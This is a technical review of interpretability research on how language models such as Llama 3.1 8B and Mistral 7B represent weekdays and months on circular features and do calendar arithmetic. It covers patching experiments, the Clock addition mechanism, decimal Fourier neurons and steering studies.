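A more general concern is that no real prompt produces an activation that is average in every respect except the day. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often create activations unlike those the model naturally produces. This can happen even when every part of the activation comes from a real run. Suppose the real activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second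 from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that the model never uses on real text and that happens to give the expected answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch a subspace. The subspace may combine a direction that varies with the day but doesn't affect the answer with a dormant direction, which hardly varies in normal runs but would affect the answer if it did. Patching the subspace then makes the dormant direction vary with the day, which changes the answer even though the model uses neither direction to represent the day. This problem can also arise in subspaces with several dimensions, including a two-dimensional plane.

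Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often interventions succeed in this way in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew when a success depended on one. The risk was greatest when an algorithm had searched for a direction that produced the desired answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes depended on the planted pathways, for the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. Their test for such successes flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% in one setting in Qwen2.5 7B. The test missed many pathways whose neurons all stayed within their normal ranges.

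The weekday intervention is less vulnerable to this problem than those searches. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the names of the days, not the model's answers, and they found the autoencoder's plane without using the calendar task. Principal components are also directions in which activations vary a lot, while a dormant direction hardly varies. These are good reasons to trust the plane, but they don't rule out side effects from averaging everything outside it. Checking that the new activations lie close to real ones wouldn't be enough either, because Liu and Chen found that, on the pronoun task, successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did.

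Haim and McNamee changed the named day or month by subtracting the old one's centroid from the new one's and adding the difference to the activation at its token, leaving the rest of the context in place. This also shifted the models towards the new answer. But the difference between two centroids includes every direction in which the days differ, not just the circle. Engels and colleagues isolated the circle, but their activation was more artificial.

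Another experiment by Haim and McNamee is hard to reconcile with both results. They changed the direction of the entire activation to the average direction of the new month's activations and kept its original length. They call this an "angular" intervention, referring to the direction of the whole activation rather than the angle on the circle. Applied at the month's token, it had little effect in any layer, and the pattern was similar for weekdays. One would expect it to work at least as well as the intervention of Engels and colleagues, since it supplies all the features typical of the new month, including its position on the circle. Haim and McNamee conclude that direction alone controls the answer only in the later layers, at the last token. That doesn't explain why an average activation with a new position on the circle was enough to change the answer in the early layers of Mistral 7B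 and Llama 3 8B.

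## Does the model do calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle?

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 (August's number) to get 14, much as it would for "6 + 8 =", and then converting 14 into February. A model that has the months on a circle could instead make half a turn from August to reach February. Small networks trained on wrap-around addition add this way.

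### Addition by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 when they reach 113. The network soon memorised the training set, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data before it could add pairs it had not seen.

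They then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It gets the angle of the sum from two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct. With w = 2π/113, the next number would score 0.998, almost as high. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five faster frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

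Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

For months, one step is 30 degrees. August is month 8, at 240 degrees, and six months is a turn of 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, and that is February. In coordinates, August is at (−0.50, −0.87) and a half turn is (−1, 0), so the identities give

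cos 420° = (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50

sin 420° = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87

The number 14 never appears in this calculation.

Researchers later named this method the "Clock". *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* describes the same trigonometric method in a small image-generating network. But a network with circular representations doesn't necessarily use the Clock, even if it learns only modular addition. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can lead networks trained on modular addition to learn qualitatively different mechanisms.

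### Mistakes at the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" The intervals ranged up to two full cycles. For intervals of up to one cycle, the model got 82% of the month questions right, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

They then sorted all the questions by the sum of the starting value and the interval, counting January and Monday as 1. For example, "four months after November" has a sum of 15, which falls in the second cycle.

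| Where the sum falls | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

On a perfect circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". The researchers conclude that the months still have a beginning and an end for the model, even though their representations form a circle.

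The table overstates the effect of the wrap, because larger sums also tend to involve longer intervals. For month intervals of up to a year, the reported accuracies imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and about two thirds of the 78 that cross into the next. For weekdays, the same calculation gives 20 out of 21 within the week and 25 out of 28 across its end, a small difference.

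The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Using the month prompts and scoring of Engels and colleagues, Haim and McNamee found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it must have got at least nine in ten of the questions that cross the year's end right. The pattern of errors is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't rotate, and its activations provide stronger evidence.

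### Where the model combines the day and the interval

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the step at which the model does the sum. The method starts from a hypothesis about which quantities the model computes, such as the starting month, the interval and the answer. It then looks for a few directions in the activation that carry one of these quantities.

Suppose we take part of an activation from a run on "three months after January" and patch it into a run on "one month after July". The hypothesis predicts a different answer for each quantity we transfer.

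| Quantity transferred | New question or answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | One month after January | February |
| Interval | Three months after July | October |
| Answer | April, unchanged | April |

If the columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length one, the patched activation is

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

Here h₀ comes from the run that receives the patch and h₁ from the other run. The patch changes only the part of h₀ that lies along the k directions. An optimiser adjusts R, but not the model, to make the patched runs give the predicted answers as often as possible. The researchers then test the directions on new pairs of questions. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the patched run gives the predicted answer.

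They ran separate searches for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, all at the last token of the prompt. They used 3,584 pairs for each search and 512 for testing, all from questions the model had answered correctly. The search could use up to eight directions for months and weekdays and up to sixteen for hours and addition.

All four tasks showed a change at the MLP in layer 18. For weekdays, the interchange accuracy just before this MLP was 98.7% for the starting day and 98.5% for the interval. Just after it, the researchers could no longer replace the inputs cleanly, but they could replace the answer with 98.3% accuracy. The accuracy for the answer was 94.3% for hours and 85.2% for months. In ordinary addition, the two inputs were harder to separate before the MLP, with accuracies of 62% and 64%, but accuracy for the sum reached 96.6% after it.

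These scores warrant some caution because the search optimises for the desired answer, which creates the risk that Liu and Chen measured. Feucht and colleagues began each search among the directions in which the activations vary most, which should reduce that risk. The agreement between four separate searches on layer 18 also makes a coincidence less likely.

At the last token, the researchers could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. This counts against rotation but doesn't rule it out, because their probe used only the top five principal components and could have missed a circle in the smaller ones.

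### Moving a sum from a calendar question to plain arithmetic

Rotation and addition predict different activations for questions with the same answer. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but their sums are 3 and 15. A model that rotated around the month circle would reach the same position for both questions, while the activations of a model that added first should contain a different sum for each.

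Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the answer part of the activation from a month question into a prompt such as "a + b =". They used the directions found for the two tasks together. At layer 18, a patch from "six months after August" should make the model complete the addition with 14.

The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made it answer with a month. Patches from questions with sums of 3 and 15 always led to different numbers. This difference is the study's strongest evidence against rotation, because a position on the month circle alone cannot distinguish 3 from 15.

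The figure of over 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds digit in calendar questions because their sums are always small. The addition prompt would then receive a 14 with no information about the hundreds.

The same experiment suggests why the model makes mistakes when it counts past the end of the year. Patches from month questions that it had answered wrongly still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, the activation for "twenty months after October" could contain the correct sum of 30 even though the model named the wrong month. Many errors must therefore arise when the model converts a correct sum into a month.

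Patching also worked in the opposite direction. Patching the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a month question at layer 18 tended to make the model answer February. The model gave the expected answer in at least 40% of cases for each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the rate was close to its normal accuracy on questions with similar sums. So later layers can convert an ordinary sum into a month even when no month contributed to it.

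### How a model can represent 14

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary addition in Llama 3.1 8B and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. They found that the models represent a number in several ways at once. One direction follows its size, and several pairs of directions follow its position on circles with different periods. For periods T₁, T₂ and so on, the activation for a number n is approximately a weighted sum of

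n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), cos(2πn/T₂), sin(2πn/T₂), …

Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature. With one period, the numbers form a helix, because they go around a circle while moving steadily in a third direction. The researchers used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together give a more complicated curve they call a generalised helix. A period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and a period of 10 groups numbers by their last digit.

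The table shows the angles of three numbers on circles with different periods.

| Period | 2 | 4 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 72° | 252° |
| 12 | 60° | 120° | 60° |

A period of 12 gives 2 and 14 the same angle, as the calendar requires. Periods of 5 and 10 separate 14 from 2 but not from 4, so the model also needs a longer period or some other information about size. Short periods are still useful because they keep neighbouring numbers well apart. For example, 13 and 14 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, but only 3.6 degrees apart on the one with period 100.

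Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this curve by replacing a number's activation with the output of the fitted nine-part formula. In the best layer, the replacement raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect.

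They proposed that the models add with the Clock method, by rotating the helices of the two inputs to produce the helix of the sum. In GPT-J, attention mostly copies the inputs to the last token in layers 9 to 14, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs use it to produce the answer. However, they could not isolate the step that would apply the trigonometric identities, and the helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

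The short periods also appear in other models. *Convergent Evolution* describes periods of 2, 5 and 10 as a recurring result of training on natural language, and compares this to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and cephalopods.

### Decimal circles in calendar questions

Feucht and colleagues looked for these features in Llama's calendar calculations. They trained probes on prompts of the form "a + b =" to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the activations formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which match decimal counting rather than the week or the year.

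They then steered the model by changing the angles to those of another number. For example, "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across questions, the target answers became much more probable in every task, although the researchers had trained the probes only on addition.

To get this result, they had to make each circle's radius ten times larger than in the original activation. Even then, the results varied by question. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues say that the features at layer 18 may not be enough on their own to override the rest of the computation. The steering shows that these directions can affect the answer, but the exchange of sums is stronger evidence about normal runs because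 it uses activations at their natural strength.

Later work raises a further question about circles of this kind. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. They separated four claims that a successful probe can blur:

- The model's activations contain the information.
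- The activations form a particular shape.
- The shape belongs to the concept in question, rather than to a related one.
- The output depends on the shape.

In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was more complicated than a circle. It was either a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (which combines two circles). The third claim was tested by removing the directions of related concepts and checking whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, and these shapes were classified as inherited. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so an apparent circle for the answer's last digit may come from the representation of 21. Only 46 cases met the criteria for all four claims.

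This makes the interpretation of each decimal circle less certain, though it doesn't undermine the exchange of sums. A circle with period 10 could belong to the whole sum, to its last digit or to the digits of the inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that Feucht and colleagues did not test for inheritance. Their own study doesn't show whether the circles are inherited in calendar questions, because it includes no such questions and doesn't examine layer 18 of Llama. The share of inherited shapes also depends on which related concepts they chose to remove.

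### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 of Llama has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the activation, applies a simple function to one, multiplies the result by the other, and adds the product to the residual stream along its own output direction. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output directions overlapped most with the directions they had found for the sum.

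For addition, 28 neurons passed the threshold, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The researchers found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. They chose the threshold by eye, so the exact number is not important. They then zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the other MLP neurons in the layer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
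|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, intervals of 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, intervals of 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, intervals of 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The same few neurons therefore account for most of this layer's contribution in all four tasks. Without them, accuracy on calendar questions is still well above chance (14% for weekdays and 8% for months), so other parts of the model must also help produce the answer. When only these 28 neurons are active, most of the extra addition errors occur when both numbers are large, so the selection probably misses some neurons with long periods.

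The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seventeen hours after 16:00" and "seven months after June", whose sums are 13, 33 and 13. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the arrow on the circle with period 5 points to 2.

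In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends mostly on the starting value and the other mostly on the interval, and the neuron multiplies the two. These products resemble the products of sines and cosines in the trigonometric identities, although the researchers do not show that the neurons compute those identities exactly. In this sense, the model may still add by rotating, but around circles for decimal numbers rather than the calendar circle.

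Two neurons with period 2 help distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting only these two to zero on month questions moved some probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

### What number is Monday?

The weekday results were harder to interpret than the month results because weekdays have no single standard numbering, while months have the familiar numbers used in dates. When Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 1 and patched weekday questions into addition prompts, the answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. For example, a question with a sum of 6 produced 10.

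Steering with the decimal circles, however, worked best when Saturday was numbered 0, Sunday 1 and Monday 2. The researchers call the weekday results "messy" and say they have no good explanation for this numbering.

The two numberings may agree. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish 0 from 10. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, and so on up to 16 for the following Friday. The last digits from Saturday to Friday are therefore 0 to 6, as in the steering experiment. This would work if the rest of the activation, which the researchers didn't steer, indicated a sum between 10 and 16. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for why Monday should be 5.

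The uncertainty affects the mapping between days and numbers more than it affects the evidence for addition. Removing the 28 neurons more than halves accuracy on weekday questions, and this result doesn't depend on how we number the days.

### How the circle can matter without doing the sum

The interventions of Engels and colleagues are compatible with ordinary addition, because they changed the named day before the model had combined it with the interval. The later layers could then either rotate the new day around the circle or convert it into a number and add the interval.

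The two studies therefore fit together as a sequence:

1. At the day's token, the position on the circle helps to identify the day.
2. Attention copies the day and the interval to the last token.
3. The MLP in layer 18 adds them as numbers.
4. Later layers convert the sum into a weekday.

The evidence for this sequence comes from different models. Engels and colleagues intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. Rotation would also produce the shift from input to answer that Haim and McNamee found in several models, so Mistral could still do calendar arithmetic by rotation.

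Models may also do calendar arithmetic differently because they tokenize numbers differently. Llama 3.1 8B treats every whole number up to 999 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs extra steps to add them.

Even in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers have not explained two of the conversions. It is unclear how the model turns a position on the circle into a number, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how it turns 14 into February. It might look up the answer, subtract 12, or wrap the numbers around the month circle, where 14 steps of 30 degrees end at February. The circle of answers appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so it could take part in this step. Intervening on that circle would help test this.

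The study also tests only questions that count forwards. The model might use another method for questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there from July to September?" Even on forward questions, its accuracy depends on the wording. For intervals of up to a year, accuracy was 81% with the standard wording but 19% when the question asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons lowered the 19% to 13%, so they seem to contribute here too, but with so few correct answers this is weak evidence that the model uses the same method.

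## Do the positions between two weekdays mean anything?

A point between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle could represent a time, such as late on Tuesday, or uncertainty about which of the two days is right. Gupta and colleagues tested both ideas in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for either. Earlier studies had suggested that such points do have meaning, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the researchers intervened in the model.

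Researchers draw the curve through only seven centroids, so its path between them is a guess. Gupta and colleagues count the curve as a real part of the model's representation only if some natural input produces activations between the days and an activation there affects the output as an intermediate value would.

### Very early and very late

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. Their definition of a feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought a continuous circle would look more like a representation of time itself.

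In one experiment, Mistral 7B was given phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and its layer 30 activations were plotted on the plane of the first two principal components of the activations for the plain weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version lay closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

This is close to the test that Olah proposed with "midnight on Tuesday", but the evidence consists of two plots. Engels and colleagues didn't report the size of the shifts, check whether the model uses them, or compare them with shifts caused by words unrelated to time. Almost any words before "Monday" will change the activation at "Monday", so a small shift is informative only if unrelated words don't produce a similar one.

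Mistral's tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, which is another hint that the positions between weekdays mean something. But "weekend" is its own word, so it could simply be an eighth point on the circle.

### A curve through activations and a curve through outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues made the strongest case for a continuous circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, then averaged them across questions with the same correct answer.

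They then drew a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic polynomials joined without a kink, through the seven centroids. For weekdays and months, they used a periodic spline, whose end joins smoothly to its beginning. The spline passes through every centroid, and only the smoothness requirement determines its path between them.

They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens together. They compared two such lists, p and q, by their Hellinger distance:

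d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. A model that gives Monday 100% is at distance 1 from one that gives Tuesday 100%, and at distance 0.54 from one that gives Monday and Tuesday 50% each. The square roots give more weight to changes in small probabilities, so raising a day's probability from 0% to 1% changes its square root about 14 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

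That weighting helps reveal the order of the days because the model puts most of the probability on its answer, and only the remainder shows which other days are close to that answer. When the answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday get more of the remainder than more distant days, so the outputs also form a loop in calendar order.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the analysis for months, letters and ages. The letter prompts named a starting letter and asked for the letter one or two places later, which gave answers from C to Z. The age prompts had the form "Alice is 7 years old. Bob is 5 years older than Alice", with answers from 10 to 100. Letters and ages don't wrap around, so the researchers fitted splines with two free ends. Both the activations and the outputs followed open curves.

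They then asked whether two values that are far apart on the activation curve are also far apart on the output curve. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of distances. For comparison, the last column uses straight-line distances between the activations instead of distances along their curve.

| Concept | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|
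| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The low straight-line correlations for months and ages suggest that their curves bend sharply. Even the weekdays don't fit a flat circle of evenly spaced points, since straight-line distances on such a circle would correlate at about 0.98 with distances along it.

The correlations along the curve are weaker evidence than they seem. If two curves pass through the same seven days in the same order, with steps of roughly equal length, distances along them will correlate almost perfectly regardless of what happens between the days. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues also included four interpolated points between each pair of days. These points come from the splines, not the model, so they add no evidence about the positions between days.

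### Steering from day to day

Wurgaft and colleagues also steered the model, because correlations can't show whether it responds to positions on the curve. They moved the activation at the last token from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step. They averaged the results over 16 prompts.

Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together received more probability than any single day. Goodfire's interactive summary of its work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, lets readers drag a slider along both paths to see these changes.

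The researchers measured how natural the outputs were by adding up their distances from the output curve along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when they steered along the spline and 0.93 in a straight line. The totals were 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages.

They also worked backwards from the outputs, picking a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line between two centroids, and the optimised paths bent towards the activation spline. On the study's measure of fit, where 1 means a path lies exactly on the spline, the optimised paths for weekdays scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

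These experiments show that the model's outputs depend on the order of the centroids, but they provide much less evidence about the positions between them. A path from Monday to Thursday along the spline passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers on the way, while a straight path misses both. Between neighbouring days, the two paths are almost the same. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is never further from the arc than 10% of the radius. Comparing the spline with a path of straight segments from each day to the next would be a better test of whether the curve matters.

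The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Steering along the spline changes only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. Straight-line steering replaces the whole activation with a blend of two averages, so some of its unnatural outputs could come from the lost context.

### Seven steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline but intervened much earlier. They took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and changed the activation at the weekday's token in layer 2. They measured the effect at the full stop, 26 layers later. For a position u on the spline, the new activation was

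x = a + σ(u) − c

where a is the original activation, σ(u) is the point on the spline and c is the centroid of the day in the sentence. This keeps the context of the sentence and shifts only the day.

As they moved around the spline at constant speed, the output stayed nearly constant around each weekday and changed rapidly in between. The activation at the full stop in layer 28 followed the same pattern, and the contrast became stronger from layer to layer. The later layers therefore seem to treat a position slightly past Monday as Monday, and to switch to Tuesday somewhere between the two.

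Other researchers have found steps like these between inputs unrelated to weekdays. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the activation space of a trained model divides into regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. A path between the activations for two prompts typically crosses one boundary, where the output changes abruptly. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and model size. *Activation plateaus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same pattern and calls the flat stretches plateaus.

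One possible cause is error correction. Features in superposition interfere slightly with each other, so later layers would benefit from removing small deviations and passing on large ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models by rotating activations at layer 2 towards various directions. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards directions that probably represent features, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she", had more effect than rotations towards mixtures of two such directions.

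If real activations sit on plateaus, a lack of plateaus could reveal that an activation is artificial. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built activations from the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked the plateaus of real activations. Gupta and colleagues use this idea to judge which parts of the spline look natural.

They measured how strongly the activation y at layer 28 responds to tiny changes in the activation x at layer 2. The Jacobian J is the table of all these responses, and its overall size is

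‖J‖ = √( Σ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

summed over every pair of coordinates. They computed it at 56 positions around the circle and at 17 distances from the centre. The resulting map had seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each weekday, and these continued inwards and outwards as seven spokes. This is the origin of the study's title, *Spokes, not a Ring*.

The table shows the models' sensitivity between the days divided by their sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

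| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large values in the first row mostly follow from the finding about steps, because if the output hardly changes near the days, it has to change quickly between them. The last row is better evidence about whether the positions are natural, since it covers directions that don't lead from one day to another. In that row, the contrast is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL.

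The weekday names might also cause the pattern, since a model has seven separate tokens for the days and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues chose their sentences partly to limit this effect. The weekdays together have only a 2% chance of being the next token after the full stop, compared with 74% after a calendar question. When the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, the signal became much weaker, but seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had no apparent connection with weekdays. The weekday tokens therefore explain only part of the pattern.

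Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a natural activation, because researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus. The work on error correction complicates this further because the response depends on both the starting point and the direction of a change. The steps show that the model responds differently to the gaps than to the days, but they can't establish on their own that the gaps are meaningless.

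### Why one study found a smooth change and the other found steps

The two steering results are compatible because Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's representation of the answer just before the model gave it, while Gupta and colleagues intervened near the start of the computation, on the representation of the day named in the sentence.

Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so the logits follow the activation fairly directly. Suppose Monday's centroid gives Monday a logit of 10 and Tuesday a logit of 4, and Tuesday's centroid gives the reverse. If the remaining layers were exactly linear, the midpoint between the centroids would give both days a logit of 7, and so equal probability. The same would be true halfway between the activations for two unrelated answers, such as "Paris" and "seven". A smooth change in probability this late can therefore occur even if the model represents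 nothing between the two answers.

After a change at layer 2, many more layers can amplify or suppress the difference. These later layers push most of the positions between Monday and Tuesday towards one day or the other. If the model represented the two days as ends of a continuous range, we might expect some of those positions to stay intermediate.

The two studies also used different sentences, so Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment with the calendar questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 again gave steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 gave a smooth change. Along the circle, the model was 3.56 times as sensitive at positions between the days as at the days themselves, close to the value for ordinary sentences. The wording of the prompts therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

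This comparison changes both the token and the layer because there is no single token where one could follow the same circle from the first layers to the last and still control the answer. Steering at the named day produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22, because the model had already copied the day to the last token. Steering at the last token never worked before layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31.

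### Clock times and rainy days

If the circle represented continuous time, each hour would be a turn of about 2 degrees, and midnight would lie about 26 degrees from noon on the same day. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 different hours. The time comes before the day, so it can affect the activation at the weekday's token.

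They did find the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported. Early times moved a day towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. But neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, about a quarter of the way to midnight, which is halfway between two days.

Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the days about as far as clock times did. The clock times did move the days in the expected direction, but the size of the shifts gives no reason to think that the circle has a special role in representing time.

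The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The model seems to store the day and the hour as two nearly independent features instead of combining them into a position in the week.

A small shift in the plane could still matter if later layers used it. To check this, Gupta and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They included 625 ways of writing a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00", and averaged the hours on a 24-hour circle so that 23:00 and 01:00 averaged to midnight, not noon.

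Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had a similarly small effect. But a change of the same size along the average difference between "early" and "late" sentences, with its part along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

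This comparison is the best evidence against the idea that the circle represents the time of day. It rules out the explanation that the changes were too small to affect the predicted hour. It also covers every layer from 2 to 28, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a particular layer. The researchers selected 12 of 32 sentence openings because the model's predictions for them were not already concentrated on one hour, but that selection should make an effect of the circle easier to find.

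### Monday or Tuesday?

The smooth steering results suggest that positions between weekdays could also represent uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from Monday to Tuesday, the model at some point divided its probability between the two days. Perhaps the activation lies at the same position when the model is uncertain between them without any intervention.

Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that favour one day to varying degrees, from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. They combined five degrees of preference with all 21 pairs of days, both orders of each pair and 32 ways of finishing the sentence, giving 6,720 prompts. They read the activation at the final full stop in layer 28.

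As the preference shifted from one day to the other, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle. If uncertainty lay along the circle, it should have moved through the gap between the two days. In the evenly balanced sentences, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than in the sentences that fully favoured one day, but the angle to the nearest weekday hardly changed. As the sentence began to favour the other day, most activations appeared near the line from the centre to that day and moved outwards.

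The researchers did not average the two groups, because the mean could fall where there are no activations. The individual activations for days two or three steps apart formed two separate clusters. The result was similar for five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds.

The evidence is less clear for neighbouring days. Their spokes are so close together that the two clusters overlap, and it's hard to tell whether any activations lie in the gap. These gaps matter most for the question. When days are further apart, a point on the circle between them is often near a third day that the sentence doesn't mention, so we would expect few activations there anyway.

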